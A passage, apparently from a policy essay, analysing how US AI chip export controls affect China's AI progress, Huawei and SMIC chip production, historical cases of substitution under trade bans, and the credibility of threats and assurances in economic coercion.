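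However, Chatham House points out that smaller models are becoming more useful, so a country might spread AI widely without the best chips. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compared with 31% for American ones. But AI Frontiers observes that many of the users are Western companies running Chinese models on American chips. The downloads show that Chinese developers make good models, but they don't show whether China has enough chips to run them at home. Chinese cloud companies, which would have to supply the chips as well, have sold very little AI computing abroad.

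### Does weaker AI mean less power?

The third premise has the least evidence. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that economic warfare should reduce an enemy's military strength enough to justify what the country waging it loses, including any of its own strength. Nobody has measured the AI chip controls by that standard, or shown how much military strength a given amount of AI provides.

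The Soviet Union was a military threat to Western Europe for four decades even though it trailed in electronics, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that China could likewise be dangerous with technology that is good enough. China's economic strength also depends on much more than its best language models. Goujon and colleagues rate it as dominant in connected devices and the raw materials needed to make them, and they expect it to do well in robots and other industrial AI.

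Supporters of the controls can now point to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, complained of "one-way transparency", because Americans could use such a model to find weaknesses in Chinese systems, while China had no equivalent to find them first. A model that was only adequate would not solve this problem, because Chinese engineers could not repair the flaws it missed.

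Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this work. The ability emerged as the model became more capable in general, and Goujon and colleagues suggest the same could happen in biology or materials science. If so, a government that is behind in AI cannot know in advance which abilities it will lack.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that the most advanced models matter less in consumer products but are essential for businesses, where a more capable model earns more money. That seems plausible for difficult work such as programming, but companies are already moving to Chinese models for simpler tasks to save money.

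### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, American models have set every new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests. Chinese models have reached the same level three to fourteen months later. By summer 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on another index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Chinese developers blame the remaining gap largely on a lack of chips, as Alibaba and Zhipu AI both did in early 2026. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models used 800 billion weights at a time and that Chinese companies, still limited to tens of billions, were "far from being able to train" one of that size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total but uses perhaps 50 to 100 billion for each token. Training a model that uses 800 billion on the same amount of text would take 8 to 16 times as many operations as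 training Kimi K3.

These statements may be biased, because a founder explaining a shortfall to investors has an incentive to blame American export rules rather than his own staff. But several competing companies have given the same explanation, and it fits the figures on compute.

It may seem odd that a fivefold difference in compute produces a lag of only months. The explanation is that the leader's position moves very quickly. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best American models, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year. A rival with the same algorithms and 1/*k* of the compute will then trail by this many years:

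lag = log *k* ÷ log *g*

If *g* is 10, a fivefold shortage (*k* = 5) gives a lag of about eight months and a tenfold shortage gives a year. The growth rate is only an assumption, and real companies divide their chips among many projects. But the formula shows why a severe shortage can cause only a short lag, and why doubling the shortage need not lengthen the lag much.

Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in capability while the gap in infrastructure widened. The formula cannot explain that if both sides have equally good algorithms and Chinese companies rely on their own chips, so something else must have helped the Chinese developers.

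### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

One likely source of help is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's owner has already spent the compute needed to produce good answers, so the developer can get close to them with much less compute.

Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of what Chinese companies could do alone. A company might trail an American model by six months and yet be unable to build anything comparable without it. The chip controls would then look weak because Chinese developers had access to American models, and cutting off that access might make the lag much longer. Goujon and colleagues say that without better information on who is distilling models and who is renting chips, no one can tell how much Chinese progress depends on American inputs.

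Chinese developers have also never worked under a complete ban. For much of the time they could buy weakened Nvidia chips such as the H800 and the H20, and they could legally rent better ones abroad. AI Frontiers reports that, of 103 Chinese models from 2024, developers trained 100 on American hardware. Supporters of the controls cite this figure as evidence of China's dependence on American chips, but it equally shows that China had many of them. The lag up to 2026 reflects a partial ban that changed often, and a stricter one might have a larger effect.

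Test scores and release dates are imperfect measures of the American lead. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, which makes it look better than it is in daily use. American companies sometimes hold back a dangerous model until they have added safeguards, so release dates can make their lead look shorter than it is.

No country similar to China has been free to buy whatever chips it wanted over the same years, so there is no control group for measuring how much the chip controls have delayed China. The nearest comparison is with rich countries that could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. In 2025, American developers released 45 notable models by Epoch AI's definition and Chinese developers released 31, while no other country reached ten. So access to chips is not enough to put a country near the front of AI development. But the comparison cannot show how China would have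 done with more chips, because China has far more AI engineers and larger technology companies than Britain or France.

Comparing Chinese companies that rented many chips abroad with those that rented few would not solve the problem either, because the richest companies probably rented the most and would have done better anyway.

China's most advanced AI models trail those of the United States by three to fourteen months. The controls could have caused that whole delay if China would otherwise have caught up. The delay they caused would be shorter if Chinese developers would have trailed anyway, and longer only if China would have taken the lead. Several months is therefore a sensible guess for these models, compared with a few years for Soviet microelectronics. The effect on how widely China can use AI may well be larger, but no one has measured it in months.

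### What a few months are worth

A delay of a given length matters more when a technology is improving quickly, so a delay of several months can matter even if it sounds trivial by Cold War standards. If performance doubles every two years, a rival four years behind has a quarter of the leader's performance. If it doubles every six months, a rival only one year behind is at the same disadvantage.

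This argument assumes that faster progress leaves the length of the delay unchanged, which is doubtful for a ban on chips. In the formula above, raising the growth rate from tenfold to 100-fold a year shortens the lag caused by a fivefold chip shortage from about eight months to four. Each month of delay matters more at the faster rate, but the rival has a fifth of the leader's effective compute in both cases.

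It also assumes that being ahead matters more than reaching a certain level. A company that uses a model to translate documents or sort customer complaints loses little when a better one appears elsewhere, as long as its own is good enough. But when the task is finding flaws in software, whoever has the better model can find them first.

A short delay helps only if the leading country uses the time. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues expected China to have a model on the level of Mythos within months. The delay will have been very valuable if American companies and their allies fix the flaws in their most important systems before then, but otherwise it will only have postponed the danger.

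Some supporters of the controls expect a short lead to grow by itself, because AI companies are beginning to use their models to help build new ones. A company with a better model and more chips could improve faster than its rivals. But the same process might produce cheaper methods that spread quickly, and a rival could distil each new model soon after its release. So far, the lead in capability has not grown in step with the lead in compute.

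The value of a few months' delay also depends on how quickly a state can use a new model. An eight-month delay in AI matters little to an air force that takes ten years to develop a fighter, but it matters more to an intelligence agency that can start using a new model for hacking on the day it gets it.

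## Whether bans make the target build its own

A ban could defeat its own purpose if it pushed the target state to make what it can no longer buy. Critics of the chip controls say this is happening in China. They are right only if the controls have led China to replace foreign chips with its own faster than it would have anyway.

As with the estimates of delay, nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. A simple before-and-after comparison overstates the ban's effect, because Chinese chipmakers would have shared in the worldwide boom in AI chips under any policy. They make far more AI chips than they did in 2022, but so do companies elsewhere. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Nvidia's output roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

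Market share is an even worse guide. Suppose Chinese buyers get 900,000 Nvidia chips and 100,000 Chinese ones a year. If a ban stops all Nvidia sales, the Chinese makers' share jumps from 10% to 100%, even if they make no extra chips. The example's starting point is realistic, since Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute before the controls at 90%.

### Four earlier replacements

| What the target could not freely buy | What it built | Time taken | How good it was |
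|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery, from 1774 | Spinning mills in the United States and Europe | About 16 years to the first successful American mill | Good enough to compete in a protected market |
| Large Western computers, under CoCom | Soviet-bloc copies of the IBM 360 | About seven years after IBM's first deliveries | Ran IBM's software, but slower and less reliable |
| A more powerful American supercomputer for India, late 1980s | PARAM 8000 | Three years | Useful for some problems, but below the best American machines |
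| Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, 2015 | Sunway TaihuLight | About a year | The world's fastest on the standard test |

Britain banned the export of textile machines but sold the yarn they made, so foreign mill owners struggled to get equipment and had to compete with cheap British yarn. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, got a spinning frame running in Rhode Island in 1790, working largely from memory. American mills multiplied only after President Jefferson's embargo on foreign trade at the end of 1807 cut off British yarn. The number of spindles rose from about 8,000 to about 31,000 in two years.

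The economist Réka Juhász found a similar effect in France in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018). Napoleon's blockade of British trade made British yarn much harder to get in northern France than in the south, where smugglers could still bring it in. Juhász compared regions' spinning capacity before and after the blockade and found that it grew more in the better-protected regions. In both countries, mills grew because competing imports disappeared, while Britain's ban on exporting machines only made the mills harder to build.

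The Soviet copies of the IBM 360 are weaker evidence that bans make the target build its own technology. The Soviet Union had been designing computers since around 1950 and would have kept making them under any Western policy. It copied IBM mainly to use the huge amount of software written for the 360. By the time the copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next generation.

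India's PARAM supercomputer is a better case for the critics. After Washington refused to sell India the supercomputer it wanted, the Indian government set up a new organisation in 1988 to build one. But the engineers used British-designed processors that they could freely import, so they didn't have to make their own chips.

The timing is evidence against TaihuLight, the most often cited example of a ban making its target build its own chips. The United States refused to export Intel processors for Tianhe-2, an older Chinese supercomputer, in 2015, and TaihuLight topped the world rankings in June 2016. A year is too short to design a new processor and build 40,960 of them. Another Chinese supercomputer had used the same family of processors in 2011, so the programme was well under way before the refusal. TaihuLight was also unbalanced, and was slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends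 heavily on memory. Tianhe-2 got its upgrade two or three years late, with a Chinese accelerator in place of Intel's chips. That accelerator is probably the clearest case of a replacement caused by the refusal.

### What a replacement needs

Replacing a banned product costs less per unit in a big market. If a chip costs $500 million to design, a company has to recover $50,000 on each chip if it sells 10,000, but only $500 if it sells a million. India's market for supercomputers was tiny, but China's market for AI chips is probably the second largest in the world, so Huawei can expect to recover its costs if it can make enough chips.

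Building a substitute also requires tools and parts. India could buy processors in Europe, and Slater needed little more than wood, iron and a good blacksmith. A modern chip factory needs hundreds of specialised machines, some of which have only one supplier.

The hardest condition to meet is a slow-moving frontier. Slater copied a design that was more than twenty years old, and it still made good yarn. AI chips improve too quickly for that. If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's, a maker who stays four years behind will always make chips about a seventh as fast as the leader's. Even unrestricted companies struggle to keep up. The same study found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the gap with Nvidia, but not by enough to change the market much. Both can use the best factories in Taiwan, so export controls can't be the only reason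 that Huawei trails.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many of its Ascend AI chips it makes, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output alone at 800,000. McGuire had used that same figure as a deliberately aggressive scenario because it was double the highest public estimate at the time.

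Epoch AI's model puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. Each Ascend is also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of the model's uncertainty, the figure reaches only 6%.

Some of Huawei's announced plans have been higher than this. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of 600,000 for one model, the 910C, while Epoch AI expects about 430,000. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of a future training chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

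The newest model, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is more than three times the H20's score, about half the H200's and a seventh of the B300's. It is also lower than the score of the earlier 910C. McGuire saw this drop as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI's explanation supports that view. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through Sophgo, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC.

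SMIC's difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of phone chips work at 137 square millimetres, but only 12% of chips would work at 800. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 contains two of about 400. At the example's defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. More pieces would also fit on each wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many good ones per wafer. The 70% is an illustration, not a measurement of SMIC's yields, but the gain from smaller pieces explains why Huawei would accept a weaker chip.

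### What SMIC can make

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers (7-nanometre generation or better) a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. It also found that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. If that is right, SMIC no longer limits how many Ascends Huawei can make, although it still limits their quality.

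SMIC has improved its technology without EUV machines. Its latest process packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. However, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's process falls short of modern ones in speed and efficiency. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next chips. Production also takes longer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, while a similar chip at TSMC takes about three.

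SMIC's excellent financial results are weak evidence of progress on AI processors. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These chips go into AI servers, and SMIC can make many of them with older equipment.

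### Memory and the stockpile

High-bandwidth memory is what limits the number of Ascend chips today. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides them by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 control or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
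| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are guesses based on unusual jumps in two distributors' sales.

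Huawei has responded sensibly to the shortage by selling different chips for two stages of inference. The 950PR is for the stage in which a model reads the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Huawei keeps the scarce memory for the 950DT, which suits the stage in which the model writes its answer.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory, to raise its capacity for this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. By then the memory shortage will have eased considerably, but Nvidia's chips will be further ahead. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18%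 of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Lithography

Chinese toolmakers do well in etching and in depositing thin layers of material, but they find lithography much harder. In July 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, which chipmakers need for multipatterning. Factories are now testing whether the machines work reliably in production. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) puts China's output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130.

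EUV is further off. In October the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and said 90% of its components were Chinese. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's commercial machines need 250 watts or more. A weak source exposes wafers too slowly for a factory to make money. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but an EUV machine also needs very precise mirrors and stages.

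Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of it in mass production. He thought the latest announcement might be partly intended to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. South Korean experts have seen many such announcements, but their country's chipmakers also compete with China's.

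### The case that the controls created a market

Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend. Nvidia's chips were better, and programmers had spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The first company to switch would have had to rewrite its programs and find the faults in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, while its competitors kept using Nvidia's chips.

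A ban solves this problem for Huawei by making everyone switch together. Each new customer finds faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next customer has an easier time. Epoch AI expects this to improve CANN, though CANN has a long way to go. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. By June 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend, which is progress, although running a finished model is easier than training one.

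Huawei's sales fit this account. Its chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei would hold about half the market. The chipmaker SMIC has gained too. James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) describes its AI customers as a captive market, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

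Brookings also cites Huawei's phones. The United States cut the company off from advanced chips in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Huawei had previously bought such processors from TSMC and would very probably have continued to. This is strong evidence that the ban moved manufacturing to China, because Huawei had no other reason to leave a better and cheaper supplier.

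### The case that China would have done it anyway

China had decided to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government published a national plan for integrated circuits in June 2014 and that autumn set up an investment fund known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion). The targets published alongside the Made in China 2025 programme, announced in 2015, were for the country to supply 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

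Chinese companies were also developing advanced chips before the October 2022 rule. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin mining by 2021, more than a year before the rule, though the United States had already put it on the Entity List and helped block delivery of its EUV machine.

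Brookings compares the present situation with that of UnionPay, the Chinese payment network. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years, accepting worse service until UnionPay could compete. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case that bans make the target build its own, because no foreign government had refused to sell China payment services. Beijing protected UnionPay on its own initiative and could have done the same for Huawei. Officials have since begun to do so by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips.

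But the early policy achieved little by itself. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied only about 16% of the country's chip market in 2020, far below the 40% target, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. Subsidies had paid for factories without persuading customers to give up better imports. The state invested more as American restrictions tightened, with a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Some of that increase would have come anyway, because advanced factories keep getting more expensive.

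McGuire adds that controls on tools have kept SMIC from moving past the 7-nanometre generation, so Huawei cannot improve its chips as quickly as Nvidia. McGuire takes Huawei's small output as evidence that the controls work. It is good evidence that they limit production, but it doesn't rule out that they have also made Chinese companies try harder to build their own chips.

The controls have probably sped up China's replacement of foreign technology in chip design, software and memory, where Chinese companies mainly lacked customers or urgency. They have probably slowed it in advanced manufacturing, where the companies mainly lacked machines.

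### Studies of patents and firms

Economists call it induced innovation when a shortage or a change in prices leads people to invent substitutes. Walker Hanlon studied a well-documented case in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015). When the American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of American cotton, British inventors responded by patenting more machines suited to the lower-quality cotton still available from India.

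China's restriction of rare earth exports around 2010 is a closer parallel. Using patent and trade data, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths innovated and exported more after the restrictions. Rare earths are an input, however, and the affected companies could buy whatever machinery they needed to find substitutes.

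*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) compared technology fields by how much American and Chinese patents in each field drew on each other. As the two countries' technology separated, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. This suggests that the companies spent effort reinventing things they could previously have bought. The data mostly come from before October 2022, and patent counts don't measure whether a factory can make the invention at a reasonable cost.

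No comparable study has isolated the effect of the chip controls on Chinese AI chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that the controls correlate with faster Chinese production, but so does the AI boom, which began within weeks of the first controls.

### Why bans on chips and bans on tools pull in different directions

A factory's output depends on how much customers want and how much the factory can make:

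domestic output = the smaller of demand and capacity

A ban on Nvidia chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking tools reduces China's capacity to make them. Suppose Chinese buyers want 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips a year when they can also get Nvidia's, and 4 million when they can't. If Huawei can make 5 million, the chip ban doubles its output. If controls on tools and memory limit it to 1.5 million, the chip ban adds nothing to its output that year, though it lets Huawei raise prices and gives it more money and more reason to expand.

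Huawei currently seems to be in the second situation, since it admits that it can't meet demand. That weakens the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei down. Huawei would still sell nearly everything it could make, and China would have the American chips as well. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The argument for selling will become stronger if CXMT expands as planned, because Huawei would then have chips to sell that compete with Nvidia's.

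Britain sold textiles abroad but withheld the machines that made them, which was the combination least likely to encourage other countries to develop replacements. The United States has mostly withheld both AI chips and the tools for making them. Its tool controls also shield Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. A Chinese factory that could buy from ASML would have little reason to test an unproven machine from Shanghai, and without such tests the toolmaker would learn much more slowly. The United States tried to limit this effect in October 2022 by also restricting components for Chinese toolmakers.

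Restrictions on some tools also lead engineers to rely on others. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Epoch AI found that most of the bonding machines this requires fall outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei has used the method in a phone chip but doesn't expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to stack circuits that are already much denser.

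## When the target's trust matters and when it does not

A Chinese laboratory that cannot get Nvidia's best chips has less compute whether or not its managers trust the American government. Trust matters when the target is deciding whether to buy or bargain. A company planning a data centre around American chips has to guess whether it will be able to buy more of them next year. A government considering concessions to Washington has to guess whether Washington will then lift the ban. The effect of distrust on a control therefore depends on what the controlling state is trying to achieve.

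### Four aims of an export control

The simplest aim of an export control is denial, or keeping a capability from the target whatever the target does. Another is conditional pressure, in which the state uses the control as a threat or bargaining chip and offers to lift it if the target does what it asks. A state may also want to keep the target dependent by selling it goods just good enough that it doesn't develop its own. Or it may want to raise revenue by charging exporters for permission to sell.

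These aims conflict. A state cannot deny a technology to a target while earning revenue from selling a lot of it there, and it gives up denial if it trades away a restriction for a concession. Dependence and pressure seem to go together, because a threat to cut off supply hurts a dependent customer most, but a customer that has been threatened once has good reason to look for another supplier.

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the target gives in to "an articulated political demand". By that definition, a ban that no concession can lift isn't coercion. Research on why sanctions so often fail to win concessions is therefore little help in judging whether denying a target technology works.

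### Denial in Paris, rewards and punishments in Washington

CoCom's members agreed, some of them reluctantly, to deny the Soviet Union important military technology. American law had always allowed export controls for broader purposes. According to the National Academies, one of the three objectives of the Export Control Act of 1949 was to help the president carry out foreign policy.

Presidents used this freedom. After Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents in 1978, President Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported that he also required licences for oil technology exports, which threatened the $144 million sale of a plant for making drilling equipment. Carter was using the control as a punishment, since the trials had not made the computer any more dangerous.

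*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes several such efforts. Some of Carter's officials wanted "conditioned flexibility", which meant controlling goods that CoCom allowed, such as oil and gas exploration equipment, to influence Soviet behaviour. At other times, State Department officials wanted to loosen controls to encourage Moscow to sign arms control agreements.

American exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, because they could not be sure of fulfilling the contracts they signed. The other CoCom governments refused to let the organisation become "a political instrument", because they had agreed to keep weapons technology from the Soviet Union, not to punish it for its trials.

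A Soviet ministry had to plan differently for the two kinds of control. If CoCom would never let it buy a certain computer, the ministry could plan to steal or copy one. If it was negotiating for American drilling equipment, it had to consider that the next dissident trial or invasion might end the deal.

### What American officials have wanted from the chip controls

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan argued for denial in a speech, saying that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. He also called export controls an asset that could "impose costs on adversaries", citing the sanctions on Russia as his example.

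By 2025 officials were giving other reasons. When the Trump administration decided to allow H20 sales again that July, Howard Lutnick told reporters that the decision was part of a deal with China over rare earth magnets. In that account, the control was a bargaining tool. He also told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A month later, the government's 15% share of the proceeds added revenue as a third reason.

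A government can reasonably have different aims for different chips. It might deny China the B300 but sell it the H20 to keep its programmers using Nvidia's software. Lutnick more or less described that policy. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that using controls as "negotiating chits" compromises the goal of limiting the rival's military capabilities. Using them this way also leaves Chinese buyers unsure whether they were refused a chip for security reasons, in which case they should expect the refusal to last, or because of a trade dispute, in which case they might get the chip next month.

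### Four things a target may doubt

People often speak of trust between states as one thing, but a target may have four separate doubts about an export control.

The target may doubt that the threat is real. If the United States threatens to cut off a product that earns its companies billions of dollars, the target may expect lobbyists to prevent the cutoff.

An assurance is a promise to withhold or end the punishment if the target complies. The target may doubt that promise, expecting the controlling state to take the concession and keep the ban.

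The target of an export control may doubt that supply will continue even when nobody is making a threat, since a buyer may notice that the rules change often.

Finally, the target may fear that the goods have been tampered with. A chip, for example, could contain a hidden way to disable it or copy its data. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this. Gus Weiss, who worked for President Reagan's National Security Council, wrote in 1996 that American intelligence had used the Soviet shopping list revealed by Vladimir Vetrov to feed Soviet collectors faulty goods, including doctored computer chips and flawed turbines. Weiss had proposed the scheme and was proud of it, and he may have exaggerated its results.

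The doubts don't always occur together. A Chinese company may fully believe that Nvidia's chips are honest and still expect Washington to stop the next shipment. Each doubt also matters for different aims:

| Aim of the control | What the target has to believe for it to work | What the target may do if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Nothing | Try harder to smuggle, rent or build, as it probably would anyway |
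| Conditional pressure | The threat is real and compliance will bring relief | Refuse the demand |
| Dependence | Supply will continue and the goods are honest | Buy less and develop its own |
| Revenue | Supply will continue and the goods are honest | Buy less, which leaves less to charge for |

Even denial depends on a threat to suppliers, though they are not the target. Companies such as TSMC have to believe that the United States will punish them for breaking the rules.

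### The assurance dilemma

Powerful states often fail to make others do what they want. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites three counts of how often American threats have succeeded: 18%, 29% and 31%. The usual explanation for failure is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or that it could bear the punishment. Pauly argues that targets often believe the threat but refuse because they expect to be punished whatever they do.

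Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a state's threat more believable can make its assurance less believable. For example, a president who wants to show resolve may ask Congress to write sanctions into law. The target then has more reason to expect the sanctions, but also more reason to doubt that the president can lift them.

A target may have several reasons to expect punishment even if it complies. The controlling state may have wanted to hurt it all along and made the demand only as a pretext. Or that state may have several complaints and apply one punishment to all of them, so that settling one brings no relief. Other governments or a legislature, which Pauly calls spoilers, may be able to keep the punishment going. The concession may also reveal something that makes the target's enemies angrier, such as a secret weapons programme.

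These problems could all arise with the chip controls. The United States has put Chinese organisations on the Entity List for many reasons besides chips, so a concession on one subject might not get a company off the list. The AI Overwatch Act would stop the president from trading away the restriction on Blackwell-class chips. And a Chinese company that let inspectors into its data centres to prove it had followed one rule might reveal that it had broken another.

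Pauly tested the theory on American-led efforts to stop four countries from getting nuclear weapons, using government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. South Africa's leaders refused to give up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Saddam told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and saw no reason to choose the inspectors. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after American and British officials worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him once he disarmed. They also privately showed the Libyans how much they already knew about the programme, so that confessing would reveal little.

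Iran is the best comparison because it faced similar pressure twice. Under sanctions, its oil exports fell to just over a million barrels a day before it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. President Trump withdrew from that deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Exports fell to the same level by the middle of that year and below half a million barrels a day in 2020, but this time Iran enriched more uranium. It conceded less under greater economic pressure, as Pauly's theory predicts after a broken promise. The comparison is imperfect because Iran may also have been waiting for a new American president.

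An earlier Iranian decision counts against the theory. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon although nobody had offered it an assurance. Pauly accepts that the theory "fails this test", but notes that the concession was partial and some of the work continued in secret. A frightening enough threat can apparently make up for a weak assurance.

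### Power, restraint and a survey about islands

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a target is more likely to believe a stronger state's threats, because that state can carry them out more easily. The target is also less likely to believe its assurances, because a stronger state can more easily make new demands after the target has complied. In their theory, a powerful state can solve this problem by earning a reputation for restraint, which means keeping its bargains and not demanding more from those who comply.

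They tested this in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis with China in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

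Chinese superiority made the threat more believable by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable by about 0.2. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable by about 0.3 points but had no clear effect on how believable the threat was. A record of restraint also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

In the experiment, Chinese superiority made respondents slightly more willing to give in, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that powerful states would do better if they were weaker. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could make a target less willing to give in when it already takes the threat very seriously, since the power would then add little to the threat and still weaken the assurance. The United States may well be in that position with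 its chip controls, because China has seen it impose them many times.

The experiment also differs from the case of chips. The respondents were ordinary Americans playing the part of policy advisers and judging China, and they had nothing to lose. Chinese officials judging the United States would draw on long memories of real events, not a paragraph about Vietnam. Still, the experiment shows fairly well that people can believe a threat without believing the promise that goes with it.

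### A small model of compliance

Simple arithmetic shows how much a weak assurance can cost the state that gives it. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Let *P* be the harm that the punishment does to the target, *t* the chance of punishment if it defies, and *a* the chance of relief if it complies. The target compares two expected costs:

cost of defying = *t* × *P*

cost of complying = what it has to give up + (1 − *a*) × *P*

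It complies only if the second cost is lower, which means that what it has to give up must be worth less than this:

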